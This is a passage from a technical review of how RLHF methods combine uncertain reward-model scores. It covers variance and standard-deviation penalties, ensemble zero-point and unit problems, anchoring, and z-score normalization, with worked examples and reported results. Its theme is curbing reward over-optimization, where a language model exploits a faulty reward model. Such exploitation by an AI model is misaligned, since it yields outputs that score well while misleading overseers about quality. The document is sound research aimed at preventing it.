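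For example, suppose four of five models give response A a score of 4 and the fifth gives it −1. A then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The first four models give response B a score of 1.75 and the fifth gives it 0.5, for a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Let λ be 0.25 and k be 0.5:

| | Variance rule | Standard-deviation rule | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | A (2.00 against 1.44) | A (2.00 against 1.25) | B (0.5 against −1) |
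| After adding 10 | A (12.00 against 11.44) | A (12.00 against 11.25) | B (10.5 against 9) |
| After doubling | B (2.75 against 2.00) | A (4.00 against 2.50) | B (1 against −2) |
| After negation | B (−1.56 against −4.00) | B (−1.75 against −4.00) | B (−1.75 against −4) |

Doubling the scores raises A's mean from 3 to 6, but it also raises A's variance penalty from 1 to 4, so A is still worth 2. B's penalty is small, so B keeps nearly all of its gain and overtakes A. The switch happens once the scores are multiplied by more than 1.6.

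Since λs² is (λs) × s, the variance rule is also a standard-deviation rule whose k is λs instead of a constant. In the example, the effective k is 0.5 for A and 0.125 for B. After the doubling it is 1 for A and 0.25 for B, so the optimizer is more cautious about both even though λ is unchanged.

### Penalties that go below every model's score

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance rule from one formula. It is the exponential average that belongs to multiplier preferences, here applied to the distribution of possible rewards for a response:

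V = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the variance rule, with λ = 1/(2β).

Like other variational rules, the full formula depends on the unit. With β = 2, which corresponds to the λ of 0.25 above, it picks A on the original scores (1.65 against 1.43) and B after the doubling (2.69 against 1.17). But the full formula never values a response below the lowest score in the ensemble, while the variance rule can. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score and two a low one. At small β, the variance rule values the response below even the two low scores, which no weighting of the ten models could produce.

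The same thing happens to response A if we multiply its scores by 5. Four models now give it 20 and the fifth gives it −5, so its mean is 15 and its variance is 100. Its value under the variance rule is 15 − 0.25 × 100 = −10. An optimizer using this rule would choose a response that all five models score at −6 over A, even though all five score A higher.

The standard-deviation rule can make the same mistake if k is too large, regardless of the unit. With k = 1, a response with scores of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 gets a value of −0.8, less than a response that every model scores at 0. With five models, this can't happen if k is at most 0.5 (for n models, the limit is 1/√(n − 1)), because the rule is then a form of maxmin. It gives the lowest weighted average that an adversary could produce by moving weight, within a fixed limit, from high-scoring models to low-scoring ones. For A, at k = 0.5, the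 adversary cuts the weight on each of the four favourable models from 20% to 15% and raises the fifth model's to 40%. This gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2, as in the table.

There is some reason to distrust a response that one reward model scores far higher than the others do. Coste and colleagues want to stop a language model from exploiting a single faulty reward model, and a lone high score is what such exploitation would look like. Ignoring the suspicious score would be a sensible remedy. The variance rule can go further and value the response below the lowest score from any model, and whether it does so can depend on an accident of training.

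### Experiments with five-model ensembles

To measure over-optimization, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This model labeled the better response in each pair for 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Their standard ensemble had five reward models, trained on identical data with different random seeds.

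They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score; they used n up to 12,500. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model's weights in small steps; they usually ran it for 3,000 steps.

With best-of-n, there was no over-optimization under the minimum or the variance rule, while the plain mean did over-optimize on the noisy labels. All three ensemble methods raised the final gold score, by up to about 30% over a single reward model on clean labels and up to about 75% on noisy ones. With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty, for which a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate it, and performance suffered noticeably.

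They also compared each ensemble's final responses with those from single reward models, using the gold model as judge. These are the win rates with noisy labels, for reward models of three sizes:

| Optimizer and reward model size | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
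| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 44 million | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The minimum has no coefficient to set and doesn't depend on the reward's unit. In these experiments it always came within 3 percentage points of the variance rule, so strict invariance reduced performance only slightly.

Besides the λ of 0.5, Coste and colleagues used 0.1 in a PPO run that tracked disagreement among the reward models. On noisy labels, the variance grew by about 20% during that run, but by about 2.5 times when they optimized the mean. The guide to their code, *llm optimization*, also uses 0.5 as the default for best-of-n and 0.1 in its PPO example. Neither the paper nor the guide describes normalizing the rewards before combining them.

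The paper reports that most reasonable values of λ worked well, so there may be no need to tune it. This is also indirect evidence that the method tolerates some rescaling of the scores because, leaving the KL penalty aside, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 on the same models has the same effect as keeping it at 0.1 and multiplying every score by 5. The λ of 0.5 also worked for three sizes of reward model, with and without label noise. But all of those models came from one training recipe, and the paper doesn't report how widely their scores were spread. A model from another recipe, with scores spread ten times as widely, could easily fall outside the range that worked.

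### Variance against standard deviation in Bayesian reward models

Researchers can also estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained one with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. They then used a Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the training objective curves around the learned correction. Where the objective is nearly flat, quite different corrections would have fitted the data almost as well. The method converts this uncertainty about the correction into a normal distribution for each response's reward, with variance Λ, which should be larger for responses unlike the training data.

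Yang and colleagues compared subtracting a standard-deviation penalty, k√Λ, with subtracting a variance penalty, kΛ. Their set-up resembled that of Coste and colleagues, with best-of-n sampling on 1,000 prompts and a reward model built on a 70-million-parameter language model. For k of 1, 3, 5 and 10, the two penalties performed about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty. When k was raised to 30, performance fell more with the standard-deviation penalty, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the variance penalty is more robust.

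This conclusion may only hold in the reward unit Yang and colleagues used. The same k gives equal penalties only when Λ is 1. If a typical standard deviation is 0.2, then at k = 30 the standard-deviation penalty is 6 points and the variance penalty is 1.2, which would explain why the variance penalty does less harm. If every reward is multiplied by 10, the penalties become 60 and 120, or 6 and 12 in the old unit, so the variance penalty is now larger. Yang and colleagues plot normalized scores, so their plots don't show whether the variances were above or below 1. A fairer test would choose each penalty's coefficient separately so that the two penalties have the same average.

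### Moving a coefficient to another reward model

A λ of 0.5 that works well with one ensemble may give almost any degree of caution with another, because the penalty is λ times the variance. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measured how much ten independently trained reward models disagreed about responses that annotators had accepted. The median variance was above 3.81 on every dataset, and some values reached 10. Part of this variance may come from models with different zero points. With λ at 0.5, a variance of 3.81 lowers a response's score by 1.9 points, and a variance of 10 lowers it by 5. If the scores are log-odds, a 1.9-point penalty is enough to cancel a preference that 87% of annotators share, and a 5-point penalty cancels one that 99% share. In an ensemble with a typical variance of 0.1, the same λ lowers the score by only 0.05 points, which has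 little effect.

This also affects comparisons between methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the minimum and the variance rule as baselines. The minimum needs no adjustment for new reward models, but the variance rule is a fair baseline only if λ is chosen for them.

Papers also differ in how they compute the variance. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by n, while Hahami and colleagues divide it by n − 1, which makes the variance of five scores 25% larger. Hahami and colleagues also note that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%. The unit still matters despite this noise, because the error differs from response to response, whereas changing the unit moves every penalty in the same direction.

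One repair is to measure the average standard deviation s̄ on a fixed set of prompts and responses, and to use:

V = m − λs²/s̄

Rescaling multiplies s² by a² and s̄ by a, so the penalty and the mean both scale by a, and λ no longer has units. If s̄ is 1 in the example above, doubling the scores raises it to 2. A is then worth 6 − 0.25 × 16/2 = 4 and B is worth 2.88, so the optimizer still picks A. The set used to compute s̄ should stay fixed during training. If s̄ came from the language model's latest responses, growing disagreement would raise s̄ and weaken the penalty when it is most needed.

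Dividing by s̄ is essential to keep the coefficient from depending on the reward's unit. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) instead subtracts the mean uncertainty of all samples seen so far from each response's uncertainty, then multiplies the difference by a coefficient to get the penalty. The paper says it does this because the ensemble members have different scales. At any given moment, however, the mean is the same for every response, so subtracting it shifts all the values equally and leaves the coefficient as dependent on the unit as before.

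### How newer methods handle the unit

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, recognize that a variance means little by itself. A standard deviation of 10 is negligible if the average rewards of different responses lie 10,000 points apart, while a standard deviation of 1 is large if they lie 1 point apart. Their method, PURM, trains a single reward model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. It then measures how much two responses' reward distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

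BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that have almost no probability mass in common. The uncertainty u of a response is its average overlap with up to 10,000 earlier samples. Applying the same scale a and shift b to every distribution leaves u unchanged, because b cancels in μ₁ − μ₂ and a cancels in both fractions.

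PURM then gives the optimizer the value μ − λu, which depends on the unit of reward. Doubling the rewards doubles μ but not u, so the penalty becomes relatively smaller. Suppose A and B have means of 3 and 1.5 as before, with overlaps of 0.2 and 0.02, and λ is 10. A scores 1 and B scores 1.3, so the optimizer prefers B. After doubling, A scores 4 and B scores 2.8, so it prefers A. Under the variance rule, doubling the rewards makes the penalty relatively larger instead. To keep the same choices when rewards are multiplied by a, an engineer would have to multiply λ by a for PURM and divide it by a for the variance rule.

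PURM also has a problem with zero points that the ensemble rules avoid. Most of the earlier samples are answers to other prompts, and the rewards for each prompt include their own arbitrary constant. If a retrained model scores every answer to one prompt 40 points lower, those answers will overlap with almost nothing, so their uncertainty will fall to nearly zero and optimization on that prompt will no longer be conservative.

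Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with PPO and judged it with a second reward model, fitted to a separate half of the preference data. When they trained with an ordinary reward model, performance began to decline after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, it held up until about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. A five-model ensemble delayed the decline only slightly, though they don't report what weight, if any, this baseline put on disagreement. They tried PURM with the penalty weight λ at 0, 10 and 100. At 0, PURM was slightly better than the ordinary reward model, and at 100 the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. The paper's sample code fixes λ at 10 and doesn't adjust it to the spread of the rewards.

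*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, does more to control the unit. It compares four ways of estimating reward uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on top of one language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout (rescoring the response with random parts of a network switched off), and a Bayesian model of the final layer. Each gives lower and upper bounds on the reward, β standard deviations below and above the mean. (This β is a pure number, like k above, and is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The bounds therefore move with any transformation common to all the reward estimates. For the two ensembles, the training loss can include a term that pulls rewards toward zero, because arbitrary constants in different members would otherwise inflate the standard deviation. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

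The comparison also requires calibration, which helps fix the unit. When choosing training settings, the researchers accepted only reward models whose predicted preference probabilities were, on average, within 5 percentage points of the observed frequencies. Rescaling changes those predictions, so a large rescaling would probably make an accepted model fail this test. A λ chosen for one calibrated ensemble therefore has a reasonable chance of suiting another, at least if both sets of annotators were about equally consistent. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely tuned λ partly makes up for poor calibration, which would be another reason to calibrate first.

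However, calibration on one dataset doesn't guarantee calibration on another. On RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, the average error was typically below 10 percentage points, a looser bound than the one used for selection. The chosen β also varied by method. It was 2 for the small-network ensemble and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian final layer. Although β has no units, a value can be hard to transfer between methods, because one method's standard deviation may understate its real errors while another's overstates them. *RewardUQ* evaluates only the uncertainty estimates and doesn't optimize a language model against them, so it doesn't show how large a penalty a calibrated reward model needs.

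## Ensembles whose members have different zero points and units

A common transformation is an easy test because it treats every member of an ensemble alike. Separately trained reward models can have different zero points. So suppose that member i's scores for a prompt all rise by a constant cᵢ, and that the constants differ between members. The mean score rises by the average of the constants. That average is the same for every response, so the mean's ranking doesn't change. The variance across members becomes:

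Var(r + c) = Var(r) + Var(c) + 2Cov(r, c)

Var(c) is also the same for every response to the prompt, but Cov(r, c) is higher for responses that get their best scores from the members with large constants. A penalty on disagreement therefore favours some responses over others for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Two models and two responses are enough to show this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
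|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, original scores | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A, after adding 5 to model 2 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| B, after adding 5 to model 2 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |

Both cautious rules pick B on the original scores and A after the shift. They make the same choice because, with only two models, the mean minus one standard deviation is always the minimum. The shift doesn't change the predicted preferences, since model 1 still scores A 1 point above B and model 2 still scores B 1 point above A. There is no more reason to treat the original scores as correct than the shifted ones, and the models' apparent agreement about B was also accidental.

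When zero points differ in this way, Eisenstein and colleagues write, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless".

Large differences in zero point do more than blur the result. If one model's scores for a prompt lie far below the others', the minimum is always that model's score. An ensemble of five then behaves like a single reward model, and which of the five it is can change from one prompt to the next. The variance rule from the previous section, m − λs², fails in a stranger way. Expanding it with the constants included gives:

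V = (1/n) Σ [1 − 2λ(cᵢ − c̄)]·rᵢ − λVar(r) + a constant

Here c̄ is the average of the constants. The bracket acts as a weight on member i, and it is negative whenever cᵢ exceeds the average by more than 1/(2λ). Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.5, so a model whose zero point is more than 1 point above the average gets a negative weight. If the members otherwise agree, the optimizer can then increase the objective by finding responses that this model scores lower.

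Separate rescalings are harder still to handle, because they can change even the mean's ranking. In the example, the mean rates A and B equally. Doubling model 1's scores breaks the tie in favour of A, and doubling model 2's breaks it in favour of B. A member that trained for longer and ended up with wider gaps between its scores therefore has more influence on the mean.

### How much measured disagreement is a difference in zero point

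The ten-model study in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* gives some idea of the size of the problem. Its ten reward models had identical data and training settings. An earlier paper by the same researchers, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, identifies the starting point as Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model. For each test prompt, the researchers computed the variance across the ten models in two ways: for the score of the accepted response, and for the accepted score minus the rejected score. Any constant that a model adds to both responses cancels in the difference. These are the average variances, for scores on a 1–20 scale:

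| Test set | Variance of the accepted score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

In every category, the variance of the difference is much smaller than twice the variance of one score, which is roughly what independent errors on the two responses would produce. A rough breakdown comes from modelling each score as the sum of the true reward, a constant for that model and prompt, and an independent error for each response. The constant cancels in the difference, leaving two errors, so half the variance of the difference estimates the variance of one error. By this estimate, the constants account for about 72% of the variance on Chat, 86% on Safety, 92% on Chat-hard and 99% on Reasoning.

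The raw variance can therefore rank prompts in the wrong order. It is higher on Reasoning than on Chat, even though the variance of the difference in reward between two responses is 26 times smaller on Reasoning. This second variance measures how much the models disagree about which response is better and by how much.

Even within one prompt, where Var(c) cancels, the covariance term adds considerable noise. For Chat, the same simple model puts the variance of the constants at about 3.0 and that of the errors at about 1.2. With ten ensemble members, 2Cov(r, c) would then typically have a magnitude of about 1.3 by chance alone, which is about as large as the part of the penalty that measures uncertainty about the response.

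Banerjee and colleagues' two papers handle this differently. In the 2025 paper, errors on different responses are independent, and the training objective multiplies the penalty for departing from the reference policy by the variance of each raw score. Even Var(c) does harm here, because it increases that penalty instead of lowering every score equally. Training therefore holds the policy closer to the reference on any prompt where the ten zero points happen to lie far apart.

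The theory in *Risk-Aware Alignment* uses the full covariance between responses instead. Let d(y) be the change in the probability of response y when the policy moves away from the reference policy. The penalty is the variance, across possible rewards, of the predicted gain Σ r(y)d(y). Probabilities add up to one, so the changes d(y) add up to zero for each prompt, and adding a constant to one model's scores for that prompt doesn't change its predicted gain. In the example above, moving all the probability from B to A gains 1 according to model 1 and loses 1 according to model 2, so the variance of the gain is 1 before and after the shift of 5. Subtracting the score of a reference response, which a later section covers, removes the constant for the same reason.

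### What economists know about combining incomparable scales

Welfare economists faced the same problem when they tried to rank social policies by combining different people's utilities, because each person's utility has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes conditions on such rankings as ways to make some kinds of information "inadmissible". For example, treating two people's utility levels as incomparable means requiring the ranking to stay the same when one person's utilities shift and the other's don't. This section applies the same test to ensembles, with reward models in place of people.

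The starting point is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. Arrow asked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. It must work for any set of individual rankings, put A above B whenever everyone does, give no single person complete control, and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals regard A and B. No rule does all of this when there are three or more options. Sen proved in 1970 that replacing the rankings with utilities doesn't help if each person's utilities can undergo a separate positive affine transformation. The way out is to assume that people's scales have something in common, and the choice of rule depends on what that is:

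| What the members' scales share | Transformations that must not matter | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Zero point and unit | The same a and b for every member | Mean, median, minimum, mean minus k standard deviations |
| Unit only | The same a, separate b | Mean |
| Zero point only, with all scores positive | Separate a, no shift | Product of the scores |
| Neither | Separate a and b | The scores of one member |

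The table omits the variance rule because that rule fails even under common rescaling. Roberts (2006) stresses that, even when both levels and differences of utility are comparable, feasible rules must ignore a range of questions about how utilities are distributed.

An ensemble of Bradley-Terry reward models belongs roughly in the second row. The sigmoid gives all members the same unit, log-odds, at least if they are about equally well calibrated, but their zero points can differ arbitrarily. Economists have proved a stronger result for this row. Any rule that treats all members alike and meets Arrow's other conditions must be the mean, so no cautious rule meets them.

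Caution is still possible, but a rule that penalizes disagreement and ignores separate shifts must use something besides the two responses it compares. The covariance penalty uses the reference policy. Another common choice is the group of responses sampled by the optimizer. For each reward model, this method subtracts the model's average score over the group and divides by its standard deviation. The resulting z-scores don't change under any positive affine transformation of that model, so their averages and minimums meet the strictest condition in the table. But because z-scores depend on the sampled group, these rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

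A third response can determine whether A or B ranks first, even when it ranks last itself. If A and B keep their original scores and the third is a poor response C, which model 1 scores at 2.5 and model 2 at −9, model 2's scores become widely spread. Its 1-point preference for B then has little effect on the average z-scores, which are 0.91 for A and −0.21 for B. If C is replaced with an equally poor response D, which model 1 scores at −9 and model 2 at 1.5, model 1's preference has little effect instead, and the averages are −0.21 for A and 0.92 for B.

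The choice of normalization determines how much a point from one model is worth relative to a point from another. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over the group assumes that the typical spread represents the same amount of value for every model. This is a sensible guess when two models share a training recipe and one has inflated scores, but a bad guess when one model correctly gives all the responses similar scores, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies whatever noise remains.

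The members of an ensemble are all estimates of one reward for one task, so a developer can hope to put them on a common scale by training them differently. Economists who compare people's pleasure may not have this option, because there may be no fact about whether one person's pleasure is greater than another's.

### Fixing the zero point during training

Eisenstein and colleagues do this with a small addition to the training loss:

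η · average of (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², with η = 0.01

The ordinary loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the new term depends only on their sum. If a prompt has one pair of responses with a gap of Δ, the new term can therefore be minimized without changing the gap. The scores become Δ/2 and −Δ/2, which puts the zero point at the midpoint of the pair. This zero point is still a convention, and it is higher for a pair of excellent responses than for a pair of poor ones. But members that train on the same pairs get the same convention, so their separate shifts become a common one, and the median, the minimum and the standard-deviation rule all still work under a common shift.

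The term does not fix the unit, because the two scores in a pair can sum to zero whatever the gap between them. If a dataset compares A with B and A with C, both sums can be zero only when B and C have equal scores. That may contradict the data, so η has to stay small. On a new prompt, or for an unusual response, the members share a zero point only to the extent that they generalize in the same way.

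To test the aggregation rules, Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five from T5, a family of language models, in sizes of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. In their pretrain ensembles, each member came from a separate pretraining run. In their finetune ensembles, the members shared one pretrained model and differed only in the random seed of the reward training. A larger T5 reward model acted as judge. The table gives the share of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the starting policy, for pretrain ensembles and best-of-n sampling:

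| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
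| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The mean, whose rankings don't change when members are shifted separately, comes first in five of the six rows, always by a small margin. The minimum comes last among the ensemble rules in five of the six rows. The results were more mixed in reinforcement learning. With the largest reward models and the weakest KL penalty on the assistant task, the judge's average score was 2.69 for the mean minus standard deviation, 2.65 for the mean and 2.25 for a single model. With the smallest reward models and a slightly stronger penalty, the average was 1.22 for the mean and 0.64 for the mean minus standard deviation.

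One explanation is that zero points still differed somewhat after the extra training term, which would hurt the cautious rules but not affect the mean. Another is that averaging five diverse models already removes most of the errors that a cautious rule would reduce. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, since every preference-trained ensemble used the term. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a cautious rule is worth much on its own. Coste and colleagues found a clearer benefit from cautious rules, but with simulated labels and less diverse ensembles.

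Diversity mattered more than the choice of rule. On summaries with the largest models, the mean of a pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of the time and the mean of a finetune ensemble 87.3%. Putting members on a common scale can't expose errors that they all make, and even the diverse ensembles shared some errors. After reinforcement learning on the assistant task, about half of the responses were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data, because most members rewarded lists.

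Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a similar-looking term that pushes the sum of rewards over a whole training batch toward zero. They designed it for single reward models, to prevent extreme scores, which they trace to excessive variation in the size of the network's internal activations. With this term, accuracy on complex comparisons rose by more than 5%, and a language model trained with this reward wrote responses that were 40% shorter and won 7% more often on a standard benchmark.

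This term repairs ensembles less well than the pair-by-pair version does. A member could add 5 to its scores for tax-law questions and subtract 5 from its scores for an equal number of poem requests, and the batch would still sum to zero. If another member did the reverse, the two would appear to disagree by 10 points on every prompt. Because batches are random, these constants won't cancel in every batch, so the term will discourage them somewhat. But it mainly affects each member's overall average, which is the smallest part of the problem when the constants vary by prompt.

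*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* subtracts the average uncertainty from each response's uncertainty, but this doesn't help either. In the example, adding 5 to model 2 changes the standard deviations of A and B from 1 and 0 to 1.5 and 2.5. The larger penalty therefore switches from A to B, with or without the subtraction.

The paper's training loss adds to this problem because it fits only the average of the members' scores to the preference data. Adding any function of the response to member 1's score and subtracting it from member 2's doesn't change the fit, so the data don't determine the members' zero points or the gaps between their scores. The members differ because of their random starting weights and an extra term that rewards diversity in their weights.

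The resulting measure of uncertainty was still useful. On a summarization task, it rose steadily as the language model moved away from its starting point, and penalizing it eliminated the over-optimization that had been severe when the researchers optimized the ensemble's mean. So a disagreement score can flag unfamiliar text even if its size has no clear meaning in units of reward. Subtracting the score from a reward is a problem, though, because it assumes that a point of disagreement offsets a point of quality.

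### Anchoring scores to fixed thresholds

A more direct repair is to collect labels that refer to an absolute standard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, do this for a single model that predicts both a mean reward r and a standard deviation s for each response. The chance that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is then:

P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

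where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to both means changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. The second freedom is new. Bradley-Terry fixes the amount of noise and so fixes a unit, but a model that also learns its noise gives up that unit. Two such models could agree on every prediction and still report uncertainties that differ by a factor of ten.

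Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values that Φ turns into the probabilities of passing each threshold. Then:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time has z-values of 1 and −1, so s is 1 and r is 0. A response that passes them 98% and 84% of the time has z-values of about 2 and 1, so s is 2 and r is 3. The two pass rates determine both r and s, so the reward can't be shifted or rescaled without moving the thresholds. The same labels would put every member of an ensemble on one scale, although Fang and colleagues don't test this.

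Existing datasets rarely contain absolute ratings, so Fang and colleagues take the scale from another model. They score each response with an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge, subtract the average score, and place the thresholds at a low and a high quantile. An existing Bradley-Terry reward model has an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and the anchors transfer these constants to the newly trained model. This would do little damage in an ensemble, since all members would have the same constants.

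It is less clear what s means. A fixed scorer gives each response one definite label per threshold, so the model partly learns from the anchors how hard that scorer is to predict, which may not match how much people disagree. Labels from several human raters would avoid this problem.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% with ordinary Bradley-Terry to 80.4%, but lowered it on a second benchmark from 59.3% to 58.2%. Learning a variance without anchors gave 73.2% and 57.7%, respectively. Some of the RewardBench gain may come from the judge's knowledge, because the anchors carry information about quality as well as scale.

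Fang and colleagues ran a best-of-n test that is more relevant to caution, replacing the mean with a quantile of the predicted reward distribution. This is equivalent to the standard-deviation rule, since the 16% quantile is r − s. Selecting by lower quantiles gave better responses, according to a separate judge.

### Normalizing each reward before penalizing spread

Z-scores are already common in training with several different rewards, such as one for correctness and one for format. These rewards measure different things, so nobody expects their units to match. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt, adds up each response's rewards, and converts the totals to z-scores. A reward with a wide range then dominates the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead computes z-scores for each reward before adding them.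 The result is strictly invariant to a separate positive affine transformation of each reward, and to separate constants for each prompt, because every group contains responses to only one prompt. This does not correct a reward with the wrong sign, because its z-scores are reversed too.

Changing the order of these steps changes what the language model learns. Suppose one response fails two pass-or-fail tests and another passes at least one of them. With a group of two, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that responses with equal total reward can receive different advantages when each reward is normalized separately. On pass-or-fail tests, a failure also lowers the advantage more when the current model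 rarely fails, regardless of how serious the failure is. If one response in sixteen fails a test, its z-score is almost −4, but if half of them fail, each failing response gets −1.

GDPO takes an average, so it isn't conservative. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a paper from Apple, replace the average of the M z-scores with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) · log[(1/M) Σ e^(−k·Zⱼ)] ≈ mean − (k/2) × variance

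This is the same exponential average that multiplier preferences use, where the result depends on the reward's unit. Here it is taken over z-scores, which have no unit, so rescaling one of the rewards doesn't require resetting k. A k near zero gives GDPO, and a very large k gives the minimum z-score.

Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 pass-or-fail criteria, and evaluated them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the best score during training averaged 0.254 with RVPO and 0.207 with GDPO. By the end of training, GDPO had fallen to 0.042 and RVPO only to 0.217. A hard minimum ended at 0.157, which suggests that a moderate k is better than an extreme one. At 7 billion parameters, RVPO ended at 0.152, slightly behind an explicit variance penalty on the z-scores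 at 0.160.

The parameter k is still hard to choose after the units are removed. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, final scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.204 depending on the schedule for k. The best schedule carried over to the smaller and larger models without adjustment, but Montero and colleagues warn that the right k depends on the group size, the number of rewards and how strongly they conflict. A soft minimum can also put extra weight on a reward just because it is noisy. When they replaced one criterion's labels with coin flips, the hard minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times its equal share of the weight, and RVPO gave it 1.2 times.

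Normalization can also erase deliberately chosen units. The medical criteria came with priorities, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. Multiplying a pass-or-fail score by 0.3 before computing its z-score has no effect. Developers who want priorities have to apply them after normalizing, as GDPO does. In single runs, applying them this way raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213 but lowered RVPO's from 0.204 to 0.078.

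Liu and colleagues found that even large weights sometimes fail when one goal is much easier than another. They suggest giving the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold, and giving 0 otherwise. This works for rewards with a meaningful zero, but it would be risky with a learned reward. If the easy reward's scores were all negative, a response would do better by missing the threshold.

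Full z-scores probably remove too much from an ensemble of reward models trained on the same task. Suppose each of five members scores sixteen good answers to an easy question within a range of 0.1 points. Dividing by each member's standard deviation scales these tiny differences up to a standard deviation of one, and a penalty on spread then punishes noise as if it were serious disagreement. Subtracting each member's average over the group, without dividing, removes the separate constants and leaves the differences small. If the members' units also differ, a developer can divide each member's scores by its typical within-prompt spread on a fixed set of prompts and responses. This corrects for inflated scores without making the members appear to disagree equally on every group.

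## Discounting a reward by a factor that falls with uncertainty

Some methods multiply an uncertain score by a factor between 0 and 1. This moves the score toward zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. Subtracting a penalty instead lowers the score in both cases.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a rule of this kind, UARD, which picks the action with the highest value of:

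J = μ / (1 + λU), where U = ασ_m + βσ_h

Here μ is an ensemble's mean estimate of the total future reward after taking the action. U combines the ensemble's standard deviation, σ_m, with the standard deviation of several annotators' ratings, σ_h, using the weights α and β. The parameter λ sets the strength of the discount.

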